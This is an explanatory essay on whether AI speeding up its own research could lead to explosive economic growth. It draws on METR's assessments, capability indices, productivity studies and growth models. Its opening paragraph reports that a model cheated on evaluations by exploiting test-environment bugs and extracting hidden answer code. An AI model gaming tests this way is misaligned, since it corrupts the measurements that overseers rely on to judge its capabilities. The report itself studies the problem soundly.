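Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three estimates reliable. The highest is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, equivalent to some 20 months of progress at the rate measured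 since 2023.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* put the doubling time of METR's time horizons since 2023 at about 129 days as of October 2026, almost the same as in January. The similarity is not evidence of steady progress during 2026, because METR had published no usable horizons for the newest models.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of a popular coding benchmark, which found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

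### The Capabilities Index and computing power

An index of many tests is less likely to run out of difficult tasks than a single test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index can keep measuring progress as harder benchmarks replace old ones. According to Todd, Epoch believes that scores on the index began rising faster in early 2024, around when time horizons also started growing faster.

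Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from what is probably a larger set of internal tests. Todd guesses that it gives more weight to coding and to tasks that agents carry out by themselves. On this version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale found it roughly on trend. One reader of Todd's article pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data. The conversion compared Mythos with models from every company, while Anthropic compared it only with its own earlier models. A company that was catching up after falling slightly behind would therefore seem to accelerate on its own chart, even if progress at the frontier had not sped up.

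*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in the index into time horizons and estimated 2.86 doublings in two months, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Todd's estimate was about 40 hours. METR's tasks are too short to show which estimate is closer.

Growth in computing power is the obvious alternative explanation for faster progress. Epoch found in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, puts the current growth in AI companies' computing power at about threefold a year. Steady growth in computing power can explain steady progress, but it would have to speed up to explain an acceleration. A single unusually large training run could also produce a temporary jump. Todd thought this was one of the likelier explanations for the jump seen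 with Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so was probably much bigger.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders had little chance of separating these causes until Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

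According to METR's description, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the material included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and of gains in training efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code written, and internal studies of AI's contribution. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

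METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Points on the index are not percentages. If each point corresponds to the same number of doublings in time horizon, a 1.9-fold faster rise in the index would shorten a doubling time of 89 days to about 47 days.

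The estimate varies with the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is catching up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to data from newer models that the public could not use.

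METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it, although it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, that is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant. Systems working entirely alone were not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR about early signs that this could change soon.

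METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in new algorithms, data, or the computing power needed for training and experiments. Its view of these limits had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident that it understood them all.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers therefore cannot check the analysis of bottlenecks or see how METR arrived at 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism in a reply reported by The Indian Express. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster.

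In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate, calculated a similar figure, 1.97, from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

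Other weaknesses remain even if METR read the hidden evidence correctly. The index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to grade. AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. And METR studied only one company, which may have used AI more effectively than others or had a good year.

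### How much faster researchers work with AI

If AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, its researchers must have become much more productive. Results from productivity studies vary widely and depend on how the evidence is collected.

The most carefully designed study gave the most pessimistic result. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could do with AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

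Random assignment allowed each developer's work with AI to be compared with the same person's work without it, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the result. But the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models, and they knew their projects well enough to need little help. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a smaller test on some of the same projects, in which an AI agent working alone wrote code that often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Time spent checking and repairing such code may have cancelled out the time AI saved.

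The trial is no longer much of a guide to current AI, though its lesson about self-reports remains useful. Kwa writes that METR could not run a new randomised trial because developers now dislike working without AI so much. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so a trial of the remaining volunteers would tend to underestimate AI's value.

METR turned instead to a survey, published in May (METR, 2026), that asked how much AI had increased people's speed and the value of their work in March. Kwa puts the average answer at around twofold. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

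#### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses code records, which do not depend on anyone's memory. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per person had been roughly constant for four years, then rose in 2025 and more steeply in 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

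Kwa estimated what the eightfold rise would imply for research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time coding, and AI helps only with the code. In the simplest economic model, output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Multiplying code by eight then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

Extra code may be worth little if researchers lack the time to think and plan, so Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, code is a poor substitute, and researchers would respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work. Coding would take up only 17% of their time, so it would need to be about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. With an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, and coding would need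 to be only 4.8 times as fast. Research output would rise to 2.75 times its old level in the first case and 2.91 times in the second.

The eightfold figure is the weak point. Developers in METR's trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they used AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the true rise is about 4.4-fold. With that figure, the gain in research output falls to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write programs that contribute almost nothing, such as elaborate displays of a project's progress, because this has become easy and fun. Kwa's final estimate was a gain of about 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

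#### Self-reports and the pace of research

Anthropic's staff reported much higher figures, which rose quickly. In February 2026 the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6. The average reported gain with Mythos Preview was fourfold, and by October users of the best internal model reported gains of about twelvefold. The October answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

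Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thought this very unlikely for Mythos and estimated a gain of about 1.6-fold.

Even an accurate figure for productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rough formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace without more compute would require a 3.5-fold increase in productivity.

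This formula allows a rough check of METR's conclusion. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, researchers must be about 2.7 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code. The twelvefold gain that staff reported would make progress almost four times as fast, about twice what the benchmarks show. If the formula is even approximately right, the self-reports are far too high. But the exponents are a guess, and Kwa's data came from several months before METR's assessment ended.

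#### Choosing experiments

Most of this evidence concerns coding, but researchers also decide which experiments are worth running. Kwa quotes an April 2026 statement by Anthropic that AI was mainly speeding up engineering rather than research judgement. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from about 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold.

Better judgement would also ease the computing bottleneck in Greenblatt's formula. If a laboratory could get the same information from half the experiments, the effect would be similar to doubling its experimental computing power. Researchers could test a model's judgement directly by giving the model and human experts the same open-ended research problems, having the same coding agent run the experiments each designed, and comparing how much computing power each needed to reach a given result.

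### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. If a new tool makes researchers twice as productive and then stops improving, the pace rises once and may later fall as ideas get harder to find. The pace may also rise for several years as AI takes over one research task after another, then level off when no tasks are left. METR's finding is compatible with either outcome. In the basic model, automated research keeps accelerating with fixed computing power only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1.

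Direct estimates of *r* do not settle this. In a 2025 review for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson tentatively concluded that the feedback would probably be strong enough. In related work, Davidson has used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If the exponent for duplicated effort, *λ*, is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 68% longer than the one before at the bottom of this range and 22% less time at the top. The range is wide because researchers have to infer *r* from a few fields where someone recorded both algorithmic improvement and the effort behind it, and the effort is especially hard to measure.

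Part of the progress that an estimate of *r* attributes to researchers may also have come from computing power, because companies were buying more of it while they hired more researchers. If Greenblatt's exponents are right and computing power stays fixed, extra labour has only 55% of the effect that labour and computing power have together. An *r* measured while both grew in step would then have to exceed about 1.8, rather than 1, for the loop to accelerate. More efficient software also lets some experiments run on less computing power, which would lower that threshold.

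In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Their two models gave conflicting results. In the first, labour and computing power replaced each other easily. The second allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. In that model, labour and computing power were strong complements, so more of one was worth little without more of the other.

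The table shows how much this affects the speed-up in research if computing power stays fixed and labour has a weight of 55%, as in Greenblatt's formula.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.7-fold | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.2 | 45 | about 320 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could make research only 2.2 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase would fit centuries of research into a year. But with the gain of about 2.7-fold that seems plausible for Anthropic in 2026, the speedups in the table's three columns range only from 1.5 to 1.8, and METR's measurements so far are too imprecise to distinguish between them.

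Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. His claim is about what AI's contribution can achieve without ever-larger supplies of chips and money, so the measured acceleration does not refute it. If he is right, AI companies could keep making rapid progress, but the pace would depend on how fast they can expand their data centres.

The economists Garicano and Imas raise a related objection, that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last. This is a real obstacle but, as with chips, it rules out acceleration only if the resources needed grow faster than the research capacity that each improvement brings. Computing power for experiments is the hardest resource to supply because it depends on chip factories, which better software does not build.

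Patel answers such doubts by pointing to mathematics, where models quickly went from making elementary mistakes to producing new results. This is good evidence that AI can do original work, but weaker evidence about the loop, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing an idea in AI research can require training a large model for weeks. AI research would be more like mathematics if models could predict experimental results well enough to need very few experiments. Tests of how well AI chooses experiments are therefore more relevant to this dispute than another mathematical breakthrough.

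The disagreement should become measurable as AI does more of the research work, although forecasts of when AI will do nearly all of it vary widely. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's internal figures after METR's assessment, thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

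The most useful observation would be the pace of improvement at a company where AI did most of the research while computing power stayed roughly constant. A chip shortage could create those conditions without anyone planning them. If the loop sustains itself, equal-sized gains should then arrive faster and faster, but if Naam is right, they should arrive more and more slowly until the company gets more chips. The test is harder while computing power triples every year, because that growth alone raises research resources about 1.6-fold a year by Greenblatt's formula. Investigators would have to subtract that contribution, which requires the kind of internal records that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

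## Economic evidence on whether faster research becomes faster growth

AI could improve very quickly without transforming civilisation. Better software does not by itself build houses, grow food or care for the sick, so its effect depends on how much of that work machines can take over. Economists usually look for the effect in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which grows by about 3% a year. They call growth explosive when it reaches about 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two years and eight months.

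Many AI researchers think a rapid transition like this could happen within decades, while most economists expect much less. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement mainly to bottlenecks, which economists see as serious limits on growth.

### How output could feed on itself

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains why growth stays slow when firms can turn output into more machines but not more people. If machines and workers are poor substitutes, each extra machine adds less than the last, and output eventually grows only as fast as the slower-growing input. In rich countries that input has been labour, measured as the number of workers multiplied by the technology that makes each of them more productive.

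If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Davidson altered growth models that economists had designed to explain recent steady growth, so that capital, such as machines and software, could replace labour very effectively. The altered models typically predicted explosive growth. Output would then fund AI systems that produce new ideas, just as it supported more people in Kremer's account of early history.

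Erdil and Besiroglu (2023, revised 2024) calculated how strong the loop has to be in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. If an economy doubles its factories, equipment and AI workers while technology stays the same, output should double too, because a second copy of every factory can produce as much as the first. But a larger economy also pays for more research. They took the returns to research for the whole US economy to be about 0.32, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Doubling research effort would then eventually make technology 2^0.32, or about 1.25, times as productive. Doubling inputs would therefore raise output about 2.5-fold, and growth would speed up as it does in Roodman's model.

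A value of 0.32 is far below 1, the level at which automated research can speed itself up on a fixed stock of computers. The threshold is lower for the whole economy because output can be spent on machines and workers as well as ideas. If output rises with physical inputs to the power *β*, growth accelerates whenever *β* plus the returns to research exceeds 1. With returns of 0.32, *β* must exceed 0.68. At 0.68, doubling the number of factories and workers would by itself raise output by only 60%.

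That margin partly answers the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which criticises such models for depending on a knife-edge. In the simplest of them, growth fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1 and accelerates to infinity if it is slightly above. The critique also doubts that returns to research would stay at 0.32, which is harder to answer. A nearly unlimited supply of AI researchers might drive down what each one adds, as a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers does in Qatar. The 0.32 figure comes from decades in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year, so it is weak evidence about an economy that multiplied its researchers a thousandfold.

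Explosive growth might not need technical progress if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each AI worker produced as much as an average American worker, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. If matching a brain took 10¹⁶ operations per second, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output to grow as fast. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in just over eight years.

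The model is less convincing about equipment. In it, firms can make up for scarce equipment by adding workers, so the fastest growth comes from spending only 30% of investment on equipment, or about $6,400 for every AI worker. By the figures the two researchers use, the average American worker has more than $400,000 of capital. An AI accountant might manage with $6,400 of equipment beyond its computers, but an AI builder could not. How fast firms could build more factories and robots may therefore matter as much as the price of computing.

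The Foundation for American Innovation also asks who would buy all this output. People have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it, and capital owners who spent their whole income on more capital might end up with something like China's empty cities. Measured growth could still be explosive, because statisticians count investment and government purchases as output, but output could grow much faster than anyone's standard of living.

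### When some tasks stay slow

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that a few essential tasks could hold back growth even if AI did everything else very well. They also showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

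A small calculation shows how powerful the effect can be. Suppose output requires two equally important groups of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so neither group can easily replace the other. If *a* and *b* are the amounts of work done in the two groups, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

Both groups start at 1, so output is also 1. If machines make the first group ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold improvement raises it to 1.98, and an infinite one raises it to 2. Progress in the first group beyond a hundredfold adds almost nothing to output because the second group limits it. Similarly, if software accounts for 2% of the economy, an infinite amount of software at no cost would raise output by only about 2%.

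The gain grows quickly as machines take over more tasks. If people still do a fraction *f* of the tasks and machines do the rest without limit, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that people would leave jobs that machines now do for free. If half the tasks are automated and everyone moves to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and output doubles again. The gain is then 1/*f*² instead of 1/*f*.

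| Tasks automated | Output if people stay put (elasticity 0.5) | Output if people move (elasticity 0.5) | Output if people move (elasticity one third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 32 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

Nobody knows which column of the table to use. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States give elasticities of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, but the table uses the elasticity between tasks, which may be different. The number of people who could move to other work is also uncertain, since a redundant accountant would need years of training to become a surgeon.

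The weak-links argument is therefore strong against the idea that excellent software alone would transform the economy, but much weaker if machines can do nearly everything. The growth rate also depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold rise in output means growth of about 58% a year if it takes ten years and 17% if it takes thirty.

The same arithmetic implies that faster growth would come late. Suppose machines take over another 1% of today's tasks every year and people stay in their old tasks. When half the tasks are automated, output grows by 2% a year, which would look normal. Growth reaches 11% a year once 90% are automated, and passes 30% only after 96%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward,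 because someone who misuses AI to break one link can damage the whole chain.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

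They then used the model to project future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. They describe even this explosion as slow, and they warn in their draft that the numbers may change.

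The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the sceptics' fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Even at 13% a year, an economy doubles in less than six years, a rate no large country has ever sustained, so that scenario would still transform the world within a working lifetime. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines will take on the last tasks, and records of past automation provide little evidence about this because no earlier machine could do research.

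### Regulation, scarce resources and slow automation

Governments could create weak links deliberately by restricting large training runs, limiting the data that AI companies may use, or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, because countries that held back would give up great wealth and military power. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, and to the machines of the industrial revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country.

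The English example is only a loose match for safety rules and professional licences. England wanted to keep the new machines for itself, while these rules restrict what people do at home. Smuggling is less of a threat to such rules, and a country can adopt them without anyone else's agreement. They could slow that country's growth for a long time, but they would be much less likely to hold down growth everywhere, because some other country would have a strong reason to do without them.

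Resources are another possible bottleneck. Cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries far more energy than people use. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold, even if people use them no more efficiently. They worry more about how long it takes to build things. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, and they think AI labour could plausibly double the higher rate. But China was adopting technology that other countries had already developed, which is easier than growing that fast at the technological frontier.

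Automation might also be slow because some tasks, especially physical ones, need far more computing power or data than others. Even a 10,000-fold increase in output would mean growth of only about 12% a year if it took 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the most pessimistic detailed study estimated that AI that can do everything would need ten billion times as much training computation as AI that noticeably affects the economy. They expect better hardware, better software and more spending to close even that gap within 30 to 40 years. They add that the last tasks to be automated are worth the most, so slow automation would tend to end in a burst of growth.

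That second reply holds only if machines take over the last tasks. If people keep some jobs by law, or because customers prefer a human, the burst never happens. The two researchers judge each of these objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but put the chance of it happening this century at only about even. They report that Davidson put the chance at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

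### Why cheaper computing has not taken over the economy

The price of computing has already fallen enormously, so its history offers a partial test of these theories. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin described two ways such a fall could affect growth. If demand for computing grows more slowly than its price falls, people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If demand grows faster than the price falls, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and total growth rises towards the rate at which computing improves. Steady growth continues only if demand grows about as fast as the price falls, which happens when the elasticity of demand is close to 1.

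Quiggin (2026) observed that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant. In the United States, that share has been around 3% to 4.5% of output since the mid-1980s. A sector worth 4% of output that improves by 20% a year contributes about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, which is useful but does not increase over time.

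In 2005 he suggested a reason why the elasticity might stay near 1. If most problems were like weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples of slow gains from computing power, buyers would keep using more computing as it got cheaper without getting dramatically better results. In 2026 he thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than that it would take over the economy, but he said nobody could tell for sure.

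His history is good evidence against expecting a transformation merely because computing gets cheaper, but weaker evidence about computers that can do jobs they could never do before. However cheap calculators became, they replaced only one part of an accountant's work, whereas an employer could buy an AI system that does the whole job instead of paying an accountant's salary. That would raise the elasticity of demand for computing, and the first sign should be a rise in computing's share of spending.

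### Nordhaus's tests

The economist Nordhaus (2015) tested this reasoning in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if information can readily replace other inputs or goods; otherwise, computing eventually becomes irrelevant to growth. He defined the singularity as the point when growth passes 20% a year, and looked in American data for seven signs that it was approaching.

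| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Such goods slightly lost share | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no acceleration | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
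| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

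Even the two positive signs, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock, were rising slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off when capital receives about 80% of income. At the trend since 2000, capital would reach that share around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official figures miss much of what Silicon Valley produces because so much of it is free. Nordhaus estimated that the unmeasured value of personal internet use was about 0.7% of US output in 2015. Counting it would have raised productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year since 1995, so the official figures were not missing a take-off in growth.

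Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting an acceleration than at ruling out a future one. In his simulation of an economy where capital improved by 10% a year and could readily replace labour, growth took about 70 years to leave the normal range, so an economy early on that path would fail several of his tests for acceleration. His forecast dates extend trends from before modern AI, so they reflect how slow the earlier process was and cannot be used to predict when a new one might begin.

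The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs an updated version, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which compares 12 indicators with the range expected from their earlier behaviour. As of 1 July 2026, it had found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

- Two gave strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital.
- Four gave mild evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of the share of computers and software in different kinds of capital.
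- Six were neutral, including growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity.

Under the lab's rules, about one in five indicators, or two or three of the 12, would reach the mild or strong category by chance. Six did, but they are not independent evidence, because three of them measure the spread of software and information equipment. The two strong results do not show an acceleration, because the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level rather than its earlier trend. A share that keeps rising at its old pace therefore eventually counts as strong evidence.

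The lab also dropped Nordhaus's comparison of the capital stock with output, reasoning that each machine would probably produce more in an automated economy. That comparison gave one of his five negative results, which may therefore be uninformative.

### Output and productivity in 2026

So far AI has affected the American economy more through construction than through productivity. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock-market boom's effects. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI debatable and not large. Three days later he put the boom's contribution to growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. About three quarters of data-centre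 spending goes on imports, which add to output in Taiwan and South Korea rather than the US.

Much larger figures from 2025 still circulate. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. He cautioned that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

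Productivity figures matter more than investment figures for the argument about explosive growth, because a building boom can end without making anyone more productive. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a Stanford lab, believed US productivity growth had doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson has long argued that a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms reorganise around it, then raises it once the reorganisation brings benefits. But by July his lab's tracker showed no break from trend in productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put the 2025 growth rate at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average.

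The latest productivity figures depend on the measure. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07%. Output per hour can rise just because firms install more equipment or cut staff. In the boom of the late 1990s, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its norm. CSIS thinks recent productivity growth looks more like that of 2009, when firms cut labour faster than output fell.

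Limited use explains much of this. The Economist reports that American workers used generative AI in only 5.7% of their working hours by mid-2025. If it had made those hours 30% more productive, total output would have risen by less than 2% over several years. AI has become much more capable since then, so these figures are weak evidence about its potential. They do show that there was no explosive growth by 2026. Both the weak-links model and supporters of explosive growth would have predicted this with so few tasks automated.

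### What researchers and economists expect

Because the data show little so far, some researchers ask people what they expect. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about an argument close to Good's, that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right. Many specialists therefore already took the idea seriously before AI did much research.

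The survey of AI researchers is a poor guide to dates or to the economy. The researchers gave a typical date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, so answers 69 years apart cannot be precise forecasts. People who build AI systems also have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or building firms adopt them.

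Economists expect much slower growth. In an older survey that Davidson describes, experts predicted that world output per person would grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them saw at least a 90% chance that the rate would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth figures and not mentioned advanced AI. The respondents also rated their expertise at only 6 out of 10.

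The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has since avoided part of this problem by asking economists for forecasts under specified AI scenarios. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist expected growth of only a few per cent a year. Specifying the scenarios separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, and the results suggest that economists doubt explosive growth mainly because they expect bottlenecks. The survey can't show whether they are right, because none of them has a record of forecasting anything similar.

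### What investors expect

People who trade bonds have money at stake, so interest rates may reveal beliefs more reliably than surveys. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer higher rates. The researchers compared inflation-protected bonds across countries and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded from the rates at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

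In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate equals 1% plus the growth rate, so 2% growth means a rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% in ten years and stay there, the real rate on a 30-year bond would average about 22%. No country's bonds have a real rate close to that, so investors are not certain of explosive growth.

Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance of explosive growth. If it happens, a 30-year bond would repay people who were already so rich that the money hardly mattered to them. The bond therefore loses about 10% of its price today, which raises its interest rate by only 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50% chance would add just 2.3 points. Government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily move rates by a third of a point, so we cannot use interest rates to rule out a modest probability of explosive growth.

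The theory also assumes that the people who set bond prices expect to share in the gains. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down.

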